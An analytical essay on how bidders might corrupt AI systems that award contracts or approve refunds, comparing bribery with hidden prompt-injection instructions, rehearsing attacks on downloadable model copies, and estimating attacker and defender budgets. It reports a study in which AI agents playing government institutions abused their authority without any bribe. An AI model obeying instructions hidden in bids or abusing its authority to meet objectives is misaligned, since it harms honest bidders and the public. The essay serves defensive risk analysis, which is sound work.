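Conscience can make a person refuse a very large bribe. Baruch Ivcher, who owned a Peruvian television channel, said he had turned down $19 million for giving the government a veto over its news programmes. He later lost his citizenship and control of the channel. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and Powdthavee suggests that this may help explain why their fraud warnings persisted.

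Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less useful if the model can't tell that a request is harmful. A bidder who bribes an official usually has to make clear what the money is for, while a hidden instruction to an AI can look like a legitimate order from the city. Con artists exploit honest people in a similar way, so this weakness isn't unique to AI.

Fear of prison raises the price of a bribe. Suppose an official who favours a tram bidder has a 5% chance of getting caught, and the punishment would be as bad as losing €800,000. The official should want at least €40,000 to take the risk, plus something for the guilt. A bidder who fools an AI doesn't have to pay that €40,000. The bidder still faces its own expected penalty, which was €1.5 million in the tram example, so the law can still deter the attack, but there is no official to deter as well.

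Offering a bribe is also risky because the official may report it. Suppose 20% of officials would accept, 20% would report the offer, and the rest would refuse but keep quiet. A briber who kept asking would have only a 50% chance of finding a willing official before someone reported the scheme. Researching officials first can improve those odds. Bitdefender reports that the stranger who approached Roque outside a bar already knew a lot about his job. But a briber can't practise on a copy of the official.

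An attacker may be able to do exactly that with an AI. If the city's scoring system used a model that anyone can download, a bidder could rehearse on its own computers, where failures would alert nobody. Suppose each new attack has a 1% chance of working on the copy. A bidder who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If half of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the city's system, the bidder has about a 48% chance of succeeding with a single real attempt. Without rehearsal, that attempt would have only the same 1% chance as each attempt on the copy. At the $2 per attempt assumed for the Gray Swan contest, the 300 rehearsals would cost $600.

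The true chance would be lower if many of the attempts failed for the same reason. The copy may also be a poor guide if the city has added its own instructions or training data. If a bidder can reach the model only through its supplier's service, the supplier may notice the rehearsals. Rehearsal is most dangerous when the attacker can obtain a close copy and test it in private.

It isn't obvious which kind of corruption is easier to uncover after the decision. Bribery creates witnesses. Montesinos's bookkeeper took the tape that brought down the government, and some of Montesinos's subordinates gave prosecutors evidence in return for shorter sentences. A bidder who fools an AI may have no accomplice who could confess. But a hidden instruction stays in a file with the bidder's name on it, while a bribe paid in cash may leave little trace. If the bidder only chose phrases that the AI scores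 highly, an auditor may find it hard to prove that anything was wrong.

Bribers also worry about paying for nothing, since they can't go to court if an official breaks a promise. Montesinos usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who cheated him would lose the next payment. His contract with one television channel required it to give him a letter of credit equal to each month's bribe, and he would destroy the letter once the channel had done its part. He could also threaten to expose people with his tapes, although releasing them would have exposed him too.

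A bidder who fools an AI doesn't have to rely on a bribed evaluator, who could take the money and still score the bid honestly, or demand more later. The attack can still fail, but unlike an evaluator's promise, it can be tested first on a copy of the AI.

One advantage of bribing a person over hiding an instruction is that the person can adapt. Montesinos said he met television owners every day to plan the evening news. An instruction hidden in a bid can't respond if the city changes its questions or a manager becomes suspicious. To keep that much control over an AI, an attacker would need continuing access to it.

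### Corruption without a briber

AI agents may abuse their authority even when no outsider is trying to corrupt them. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated governments in which AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, each with its own powers and objectives. Each government followed one of three systems, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how they concentrated power and organised oversight.

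A separate AI judge checked the transcripts for corruption, and its decisions largely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 200 passages. The table shows the share of simulations with at least one clear case of "core corruption", meaning a direct abuse of authority or an exchange of value.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
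| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is corrupt almost every time. However, their results don't give a consistent ranking of the three systems. The socialist version, which spread authority and oversight more widely, had the lowest rate for four of the six models, but GPT-5 mini did worst in the communist version and Claude in the federal one.

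The number of simulations also seems to have been small. Claude's rates are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten simulations of each government. If none of ten simulations showed corruption, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%.

The political labels don't seem to explain the misconduct, since GPT-5 mini behaved similarly when the researchers removed them. But no people played the same roles, so the study can't show whether AI agents are more corrupt than human officials. The judge counted a whole simulation as corrupt if it contained a single bad passage, which makes the rates higher than if the judge had counted individual decisions.

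The study weakens the argument that an AI can't be corrupt because it has no use for money. In its simulations, agents with objectives to meet sometimes broke the rules without a bribe. An outsider might be able to exploit this by offering an agent something that helps it meet its objectives, but the study didn't test that.

### Paying the people around the system

Even if nobody could bribe or fool the AI itself, a bidder could bribe the people who write its instructions, run its servers or act on its answers. Some of them might demand larger bribes than the officials the AI replaced. If a tender used to depend on several replaceable officials and now depends on one administrator who can edit the scores, that administrator has the kind of bargaining power that Peru's television owners had. But the administrator might sell access for very little, as Roque did.

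Albania's experience shows why these people matter. When Rama made Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025, its main job was to help people use government services online. According to an article Alfapress republished as *New York Times: Diella's creators accused of corruption*, this ended an old system of bribes for documents and appointments, and Diella would "soon" summarise bids for government tenders. Diella therefore doesn't appear to have decided any tenders in its first months as minister.

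Bribery is easier to remove from routine services than from tenders. A person entitled to a document has no reason to pay a bribe if an honest system will provide it anyway. In the tram tender, three of the four bidders have to lose, so each bidder still has something to gain from corruption.

Mirlinda Karçanaj, the director of the agency that runs Diella, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were put under house arrest in December 2025, as were three businessmen, according to Tirana Times. The agency also runs much of the government's digital infrastructure, Koha reports. Prosecutors accuse two other men, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of setting up a criminal group to rig the agency's tenders, partly through violence, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, IntelliNews reports.

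Tirana Times also found that companies that won the agency's contracts tended to have very high profit margins. At a 40% margin, a €10 million contract would have a swing value of about €4 million, compared with €1 million at the 10% margin in the tram example. High margins would therefore give bidders more reason to rig a tender, although they could also result from rigging.

The case was still unresolved in late August 2026. Karçanaj had left house arrest but had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Police arrested Agasi, who had been on the run for months, on August 26, according to *Arrestohet në Elbasan biznesmeni kontravers Ergys Agasi* (2026). A court kept him in jail. His lawyer said that another charge had replaced the hostage-taking charge, and that there was no evidence for the new one. Headlines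 collected in fax.al's *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit* identify the new charge as passive corruption.

Albania will soon add a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella in public procurement, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026). The start date is unclear. In Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the economy minister says that AI will enter procurement "within autumn", but the Media and Information Agency reported that it would do so in the autumn of next year. People still make the final decisions, so a dishonest bidder could bribe them as before.

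## How can an attacker's budget be estimated?

A city that is about to let an AI system award contracts has no record of attacks on that system. It can still estimate how much an adversary would be willing and able to spend, in six steps:

1. List everyone who would gain if a decision went their way, including people with no formal part in it, such as suppliers and gamblers, and estimate each one's swing value, V.
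2. Add up V over all the decisions that one attack could sway before someone stops it.
3. Estimate the success gain, ΔP.
4. Multiply ΔP by V and subtract the expected penalty.
5. Count the rivals who may also attack, and adjust ΔP or V to allow for them.
6. Cap the result at the money the adversary has or can raise.

If M is that amount of money, the attacker budget is the smaller of

M and (ΔP × V − expected penalty)

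or zero if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. Three invented cases show how the steps work.

### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent approve $50 refunds. A fraudster finds wording that raises a false claim's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and the shop notices only after 10,000 claims. V is $50 × 10,000, or $500,000, and the expected gain is 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000. If the fraudster has a 5% chance of getting caught and would then lose the equivalent of $400,000, the expected penalty is $20,000 and the budget is $130,000.

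That $130,000 budget has to cover all the fraudster's costs, and it averages $13 for each of the 10,000 claims. If every claim needs a new account that costs $5 to set up, the accounts cost $50,000, which leaves $80,000 for finding the right words.

An attacker's budget falls when other fraudsters make some of the claims that are possible before the shop notices. If ten fraudsters share the 10,000 claims equally, each has an expected gain of $15,000. A customer who copies the words from an online forum to get one refund has an expected gain of $15. Ten thousand such customers could cost the shop as much as one organised fraudster, but none of them would pay to develop the attack.

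If other shops use the same agent, step 2 must also include their refunds. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model many AI agents that run on one underlying model. The shared model becomes a more attractive target as agents are added, provided the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents and the cost of the attack doesn't. If the fraudster's words worked equally well in 30 similar shops, the expected gain would be $4.5 million.

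### A single tender

A contract like the one for the tram line leaves the winner €10 million better off. If an attack would raise one bidder's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, that bidder's expected gain from the attack is 0.5 × €10 million, or €5 million.

Past bribery cases give an idea of the penalty. The OECD (2014) studied 427 completed cases against people and companies for bribing foreign officials. In 41% of them, the combined financial penalties were between 100% and 200% of the proceeds. A penalty of 150% of the proceeds would be €15 million here. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, which leaves a budget of €3.5 million.

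A distant penalty may deter a firm less. The cases that ended in 2013 took 7.3 years on average. A firm that discounts future money at 10% a year would treat a €15 million fine in 7.3 years as a loss of about €7.5 million today, so its budget would rise to about €4.25 million.

Fines proportional to the proceeds grow with the contract, but so does the expected gain. If the fine is 150% of V and ΔP is 0.5, the attack stops being worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three, however large the contract is.

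If all four bidders attack equally well, each again has a 25% chance of winning. A bidder that did not attack would have almost no chance, so attacking still raises its chance by about 25 points. Its expected gain is €2.5 million and its budget is €1 million. Competition has cut each bidder's budget by more than two-thirds from the €3.5 million of a lone attacker, but the four budgets total €4 million, which is slightly more than the lone attacker's.

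### An AI that awards €5 billion a year

The third case is a national AI system that awards €5 billion of contracts a year. At a 10% profit margin, the contracts are worth €500 million a year to the winners. If an attack went unnoticed for half a year and the adversary could bid for a fifth of the contracts, V would be €500 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or €50 million. With a ΔP of 0.5, the expected gain is €25 million. Under the same assumptions as for the single tender, expected penalties reduce this by €7.5 million, to €17.5 million.

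| | Refund agent | Single tender | National system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing value V | $500,000 | €10 million | €50 million |
| Success gain ΔP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain | $150,000 | €5 million | €25 million |
| Expected penalty | $20,000 | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
| Budget before the cap | $130,000 | €3.5 million | €17.5 million |

The third budget is realistic only if one adversary can collect the profit from all those contracts, and a single construction firm couldn't carry out a fifth of a country's public work. A criminal group might instead sell the attack to many bidders, and its V would then be what they would pay. If the bidders handed over a third of their profits, the group's expected gain would be about €8.3 million.

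### How far the answer moves

Estimates of actual spending can differ widely for the same case. Firms spent about 0.5% of what they saved from the 2004 tax holiday according to Alexander and colleagues, but about 3% according to Chen and colleagues. In Posner's theory, rivals together spend the whole prize.

| Basis for the estimate | Refund agent | Single tender | National system |
|---|---|---|---|
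| 0.5% of V | $2,500 | €50,000 | €250,000 |
| 3% of V | $15,000 | €300,000 | €1.5 million |
| ΔP × V | $150,000 | €5 million | €25 million |
| 100% of V | $500,000 | €10 million | €50 million |

The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. The 3% estimate could be too low, because Chen and colleagues designed their method to give an upper limit on the return to lobbying, and therefore a lower limit on the share that firms spend. Donations suggest a smaller share. An extra $100,000 from a firm's political action committee was associated with $15.64 million in tax savings, so the donation was about 0.6% of the savings.

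Most of the gap between lobbying and full dissipation probably comes from ΔP. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, estimates that the energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008 were worth more than $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying, or about 1/2,500 of the stake. But lobbying changed a policy's chances by only 0.05 percentage points on average, so the companies' expected gain was about $200 million, and they spent 80% of that amount. The small ΔP therefore accounts for a factor of 2,000 in the gap between the stake and the spending, leaving a factor of only 1.25.

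This calculation is rough because the 0.05 points are an average across all the policies and all four energy coalitions, and because Kang's model assumes that the coalitions chose their spending sensibly. Kang's estimates of average returns imply that they spent about 40% of their expected gain. Both that figure and the result of this calculation are far closer than 0.04% to the 50% that two equal rivals spend in Tullock's simplest contest.

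Nobody has measured ΔP for the tax holiday. If lobbying raised the holiday's chances of passing by one percentage point, the 93 firms had an expected gain of about $620 million, and their $283 million of lobbying was 46% of that gain. If lobbying raised the chances by 20 points, the firms spent only about 2% of their expected gain, and it is still unclear why they spent so little.

The Waxman-Markey climate bill shows that ΔP doesn't fully explain spending. The 13-point drop that emLab reports is a large effect, yet Meng and Rode's estimated returns imply that firms spent less than a quarter of their expected gain. Free-riding may explain part of the gap.

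Bribes are a better guide to what firms will pay when they are fairly sure of getting what they want. The OECD found that bribes averaged 34.5% of the profits from the deal, and that 57% of the cases involved public contracts. At that rate, a bribe for the €10 million tender would be €3.45 million, close to the €3.5 million budget. The match is partly luck, since the budget depends on a guess about the chance of getting caught.

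Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, in *What determines the return to bribery?*, studied 195 bribery cases involving listed companies and estimated each bribe's benefit from the rise in the company's share price when it won the contract. For example, the defence company BAE Systems reportedly paid $179 million in bribes to win a fighter aircraft contract in South Africa, about 12% of the $1,484 million rise in its market value. Larger bribes tended to go with larger gains across the sample, with an extra $6 to $9 of company value for each extra dollar of bribe.

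Both samples include only bribes that were discovered. The size of a bribe also depends on how hard the official bargains, and an AI system can't bargain. Still, firms that could pay someone to deliver a contract spent a far larger share of the prize than firms that could only improve their odds slightly.

A reliable exploit would remove the main reason lobbying budgets stay small. A bidder whose hidden instruction works half the time doesn't face the voters, parties and separate approvals that keep a lobbyist's ΔP close to zero. If the city blocked that attack, the bidder could afford to look for a more expensive one.

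### What each kind of attacker can afford

The final step depends on how much money the adversary has. If the adversary is a firm, its accounts give some idea of what it could raise, but a city usually doesn't know who would attack its refund system or its procurement software. The US research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five classes of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies can prevent theft of their models. Each class has an OC (operational capacity) level and a budget, which is the upper limit for one operation.

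| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
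| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The refund fraud justifies spending $130,000. A professional hacker working alone is limited to a budget of $10,000, but a criminal group in OC3 could spend the full amount. The tender's €3.5 million is more than an OC3 group has but well within the OC4 limit. The national system's €17.5 million exceeds even the OC4 limit and falls in the wide gap between $10 million and $1 billion.

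Having the money of a higher class doesn't give a firm that class's abilities. A construction company with €3.5 million to spend can't intercept phone networks or rely on a government for legal cover, as an OC4 agency can, but it could hire an OC3 group three times. Its own government might also help if it wanted a national company to win the contract.

Insiders are hard to fit into a scale based on money. RAND puts them in OC3 because they already have access to sensitive systems, even though they have far fewer resources than a criminal group. João Nazareno Roque, a Brazilian insider, needed no budget to sell his login for a few thousand dollars.

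RAND developed the classes with the help of experts, and the classes describe points on a continuous scale rather than recorded spending. RAND also meant them for model theft, so the report leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), another RAND report, repeats the definitions with the same budgets.

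Attackers can now do much more with those budgets. In tests with AI chatbots from August 2025, people given eight hours to work on RAND's harder hacking challenges almost never solved them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. Nobody was defending the target systems, so a real attack would be harder, but an amateur with $1,000 can now attempt attacks that RAND's 2024 classes listed only for more skilled people.

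### Adversaries who want something other than money

A state at war may want an enemy's AI system to make bad decisions even if it earns nothing from them, so no contract or set of accounts gives a figure for V. Fines and prison sentences hardly deter it, because its agents are out of reach and the two countries are already fighting. Step 4 therefore subtracts almost nothing.

One way to put an upper limit on V is to estimate what the state would have to pay to get the same result by other means. Suppose an army uses AI to decide which bases receive spare parts, and an enemy wants to ground the army's aircraft for a week. If the enemy could do that by firing 20 missiles at €2 million each, it has no reason to pay more than €40 million for a cyberattack that is certain to work. For an attack with a ΔP of 0.5, that limit falls to €20 million. Both limits would be higher if missiles were scarce,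 or if the enemy wanted to hide its involvement.

The defender's loss gives a second estimate. In a war, one side's loss is often roughly the other side's gain, so if a week without aircraft would cost the army €80 million, V might be about that much. The lower of the two figures better indicates what the enemy would pay, provided the missile strike is an option.

When neither figure is available, the state's resources still limit what it can spend. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, which would be 10% to 20% of its military budget. A single operation will usually get a small part of such a sum. RAND says the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and 100 operations at $10 million each would cost $1 billion. For most decisions,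 $10 million is therefore a more plausible cap than $1 billion, unless the decision is one of a state's few top priorities.

The same approach works for terrorists and political activists, whose goals are just as hard to value in money. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, which caps their estimated budget at $1 million, however much they care about the result.

A small V offers less protection against a state than against a company. States develop hacking tools and keep them ready, and using them again costs much less than building them. If an attack would cost a criminal group €500,000 but a state only €20,000, the state could find it worthwhile to attack a decision whose value is too low to justify the criminal group's expense.

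### Which inputs are guesses

Some inputs are easy to find. A city knows the value of its contracts, company accounts show typical profit margins, and past cases show the size of fines. The least certain are the time before someone notices, the chance of getting caught, the number of rivals, ΔP, and V for an adversary that doesn't want money. The city can test ΔP by paying people to attack the system, though an attacker may later find a weakness the testers missed.

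*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from cyberattacks in a similar way. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change these numbers in one scenario. They disagreed much more about the quantities than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't be more than 1, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

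The data are poor because attackers don't publish their costs or their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Asking an AI model to fill the gaps may give false confidence. Murray and colleagues had language models simulate experts, and the models tended to give lower estimates than people did, with less uncertainty.

The national system shows how quickly errors build up when an estimate multiplies several guesses.

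| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Time before someone notices | 2 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Share of contracts within reach | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| Success gain ΔP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected gain | €1 million | €25 million | €600 million |

The four inputs are very unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest together, so Murray and colleagues repeatedly draw random values from each expert's range and look at the spread of the results. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and errors in the inputs are independent, about 90% of the results would fall between €5 million and €130 million.

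The errors may not be independent, though. An adversary who wins half of all contracts will probably be noticed sooner than one who wins a few, so the highest figures, which assume both a large share of contracts and a long time undetected, are less plausible. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the same caution applies to the €25 million estimate. A city could reasonably use the estimate to conclude that its system is worth millions to an attacker, but not to choose between a defence built for €20 million attacks and one built for €30 million attacks.

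## Can defence keep pace as the stakes rise?

A city that has estimated an attacker's budget must still set its own defence budget. Matching the attacker's spending could be ruinous, and three economic models differ widely on how much less a defender can safely spend.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002) set out the standard rule for how much to spend on security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm that faces one possible attack. Its expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage. Extra security makes the attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm should stop spending when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

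How much a defender should spend on security depends on how quickly that spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb study two families of formulas for this relationship and find that the best investment in both is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and is often much less.

For example, suppose an attack is certain to happen, would succeed without extra security, and would cost the firm $400,000. If the firm spends z dollars on security, the chance of success falls to

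1 / (1 + z/100,000)

Defence seems to get cheaper relative to the stakes as they rise. Under the formula, the best investment against a $400,000 loss is $100,000, or 25% of the loss, which halves the attacker's chances. If the loss rises to $40 million, the best investment is $1.9 million, which is less than 5% of the loss and cuts the attacker's chances to 5%.

The problem with this example is that the attacker never reacts. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, and the formula here is Tullock's contest with r = 1 and an attacker who always spends $100,000. An attacker who gains what the firm loses would spend far more for a $40 million prize. Against a $1.9 million defence, it would do best to spend about $6.8 million, and the attack would then succeed 78% of the time. The firm's average loss would be $31 million instead of the $2 million it expected. If both sides adjust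 their spending, each spends $10 million and the attack succeeds half the time.

The 37% ceiling can also fail when a firm installs its defences first, because the firm may want to spend enough to deter the attacker. In Tullock's contest, an attacker with $10 million to gain gives up once the defender has spent $10 million. If the firm would lose $20 million in a successful attack, its best option is to spend that $10 million, which is half the loss and therefore above the ceiling.

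Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts, and they exclude catastrophic losses. In one of their two families of formulas, protecting a very weak system may not be worth the money. In one of their examples, where the potential loss is $400,000, spending is justified only if an attack would have between about a 10% and a 70% chance of success. The owner of an AI system that almost anyone can fool might do better to reduce what an attacker can gain from it.

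### Security without police

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) studies systems that rely entirely on making attacks expensive. Its main example is Bitcoin, in which anonymous computer operators maintain a shared record of payments. About every ten minutes, one of them earns a reward for adding a block of new payments to the record. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent blocks and take back money they have already spent.

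Operators keep joining until their combined costs equal the reward, p, as in Posner's account of monopoly. An attacker has to outspend all of them for as long as the attack lasts. If that costs K times the reward for one block, the system is secure only if K × p is greater than V, the value of a successful attack. The reward must therefore satisfy

p > V / K

In Budish's main example, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest operators' computing power for about 14 blocks, so K is about 20. The system therefore has to pay out 5% of V every ten minutes, or more than 2,600 times V a year. Protecting it against an attack worth $1 million costs about $2.6 billion a year, and against one worth $1 billion, about $2.6 trillion a year.

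Law is a much cheaper defence. A bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every gang, because it can call the police and a court can imprison the robbers. The same police and courts protect many banks at once, and the threat of prison deters people without anyone having to arrest them. Budish puts US spending on police, prisons and courts at about $300 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the cost of protecting the blockchain in his analysis against a single $1 billion attack.

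Most organisations that use AI can rely on the law to some extent. The city knows who submitted each tram bid and can sue a firm that cheats. The law offers less protection against anonymous fraudsters or a foreign state, so the city has to make their attacks too expensive.

The cost of defence doesn't have to rise in proportion to the stakes. Budish notes that ordinary encryption is far cheaper to use than to break. If AI developers found a similar defence against prompt injection, it could protect both a €10,000 invoice and a €100 million tender. They don't seem to have one yet, since attacks on even the most resistant model in the 2025 Gray Swan contest succeeded about once in every 200 attempts.

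### When defence attracts more attack

Bono's model allows the attacker's AI to do two things: make attacks stronger and wear down the defender's AI. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment in AI, and s is the quality of the threat signals the defender uses to spot attacks. As the attacker invests, its strength h rises and the defender's effectiveness δ falls.

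Suppose q₀ is 50%, s is 1, and one unit of attacker investment raises h from 1 to 1.2 and cuts δ from 1 to 0.5. The value of that unit to the attacker depends on how much defence there is to weaken.

| Defender's investment d | Breach probability before the attacker invests | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 20% | 32.4% | 12.4 points |
| 30 | 3.1% | 7.0% | 3.9 points |

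A moderate defence almost triples the attacker's return on investment, while a very strong one lowers it. The moderate defence is still worth having because, even after the attacker invests, the breach probability at d = 3 is well below the 50% the defender started with.

Bono then considers an organisation with N systems to protect and a security team that must divide its attention between them. Without sharing, each system gets 1/N of the team's capacity. If a warning from one system also helps to protect the others, the attacker's advantage is multiplied by

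N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where γ runs from 0 for no sharing to 1 for full sharing. "Advantage" here means the effect of an extra unit of attack relative to an extra unit of defence, measured before either side has invested. With 20 systems, the multiplier is 20 without sharing, about 7 when γ is 0.1, and 1 with full sharing.

Bono proves this result within the model. He also proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided the attacker can't wear down the defence too quickly, and that spending settles at this equilibrium if it is the only one. Even with full sharing, the total risk still depends on the number of systems. If each of 20 systems has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 18%.

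Other claims have weaker support. Bono argues that organisations spend too much on their own defences, which partly just send attackers elsewhere, and too little on sharing signals with each other, but he doesn't derive this from a model with several organisations. He also describes a level of sharing above which complicated attacks stop being profitable, but the proof assumes that they are profitable with no sharing and unprofitable with enough. An attacker with a very large prize might switch to simpler attacks instead of giving up. The paper has no data on how much sharing real organisations achieve or what it costs.

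Sharing alerts between organisations could help. If a fraudster tries the same hidden instruction in 20 cities and each has a 10% chance of noticing, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. A shared alert could then let all 20 block it, whereas most would otherwise remain exposed.

### People who profit from stopping an attack

High stakes can attract defenders as well as attackers. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants to push a market's price towards a target to mislead people who rely on the price. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure of the target.

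Suppose the evidence supports a price of 50 cents and the manipulator pushes it to 70. A trader who knows the evidence can sell at 70 and expect to make 20 cents on each contract. Bigger pushes make this knowledge more valuable, so more people do the research to acquire it. In the model, greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate on average.

Early laboratory experiments on prediction markets mostly found that manipulators failed. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave them a better chance. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue was right two-thirds of the time. In most rounds, a manipulator who knew the true value joined them, with a third of all the money in the market. Manipulators earned money only by misleading people who used the market to make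 forecasts, so trading losses cost them nothing.

Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in one version of the market and 0.59 in another. With them it was 0.02, so prices carried almost no information. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version and deliberately favoured the manipulator. Their traders also couldn't bring in more money or look for better clues, so they couldn't respond in the way Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. Still, someone who cares only about the decision, such as a hostile state, may behave much like these manipulators.

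Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and colleagues cite a review of attempts to manipulate political betting markets, in which prices usually moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed bets in 817 markets on the site Manifold and tracked prices for up to 60 days. They found that manipulation can work and that the type of market affects how long the effect lasts.

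Fear of manipulation can do harm by itself. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who suspected that market prices were being manipulated relied on them too little and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the prices.

Informed traders can correct a price but not a false report from the resolver. An AI system that awards contracts has no traders to correct its decisions, although the losing bidders could play a similar part by looking for proof of cheating. Suppose such proof would reopen the tram tender to the three honest firms, giving each a one-in-three chance of a €10 million gain. A firm with a 30% chance of finding proof could then justify spending up to €1 million on the search, or €10 million if the contract were ten times as valuable. However, each firm might wait for another to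 pay for the search, since one firm's proof would help all three.

### Making an attack less profitable

Besides buying more security software, the owner of an AI system can reduce the swing value V, reduce the success gain ΔP, or raise the cost of an attack.

A cap on each decision works only if the attacker can't repeat the attack. The shop's refund agent handled $50 at a time, yet 10,000 claims gave the fraudster an expected gain of $150,000. If the shop switched from automatic refunds to human review after 1,000 suspiciously similar claims, the expected gain would fall to $15,000. The fraudster's expected penalty is $20,000, so the attack would no longer pay. The fraudster might get around the limit by varying the claims, but that would raise the cost of the attack.

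Random human audits suit large numbers of small decisions. Suppose staff check 1% of refunds and recognise half of the fraudulent claims they check. Each false claim then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud, so the shop detects it after 200 claims on average. By then the fraudster has gained about $3,000. The same audit would hardly protect the tram tender, because a cheating bidder would face it only once, with a 99.5% chance of escaping detection. The city should check every award of that size.

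A delay before the city signs the contract gives auditors and rival bidders time to find the attack. In the original tram example, cheating raised a firm's chance of winning from 25% to 65%. If a review catches 31% of rigged awards and disqualifies the cheat, the firm's chance of keeping the contract falls to about 45%. Its expected gain from cheating is then €2 million, only just enough to cover the cost of the attack and the expected penalty. If the review catches 60%, the firm's chance falls to 26%, so cheating gains it almost nothing. The review doesn't have to be very reliable to deter cheating, because a firm that cheats also risks losing a contract it might have won honestly.

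By Budish's figures, if an attack on his blockchain has to last a week instead of two hours, the necessary payment per block falls from 5% of V to 0.09%. But delay can also inconvenience honest users. A week may not matter for a tram line, but a shop's customers may not want to wait that long for a refund.

Appeals can create a new target. An appeals official might take a bribe, and a criminal might threaten a rival into dropping a complaint, as prosecutors suspect happened in Albania. Sending appeals to the same AI would also be risky, because Dutta and Moharir's AI judges often reversed themselves when challenged.

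Making awards reversible reduces how much of the prize an attacker can keep. If the tram firm earned its €10 million profit evenly over four years, and the city discovered the fraud and cancelled the contract after one year, the firm would keep €2.5 million. The city would still have a tram line only a quarter built and need another builder. Reversing a bank transfer is easier, but only until the thief moves the money out of reach, so reversal works best combined with a delay before the money is released.

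Bidders could also post a deposit that they lose if the city proves they cheated. Budish considers a similar case, in which an attacker loses its equipment as well as the running cost of the attack, making security roughly 2,500 times cheaper. But the penalty can be hard to collect. On some blockchains that try to confiscate an attacker's deposit automatically, an attacker who controls two-thirds of all deposits can withdraw its money first. A city has a better chance of collecting if it can go to court.

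### Asking several models to vote

Another option is to have several different AI models judge each bid and follow the majority. If an attack fools each model with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that it fools at least two out of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Chance of fooling each model | Chance of fooling a majority of three | Chance of fooling a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
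| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Having several models vote helps a great deal when each is already hard to fool, but it makes things worse when an attack fools each one more than half the time.

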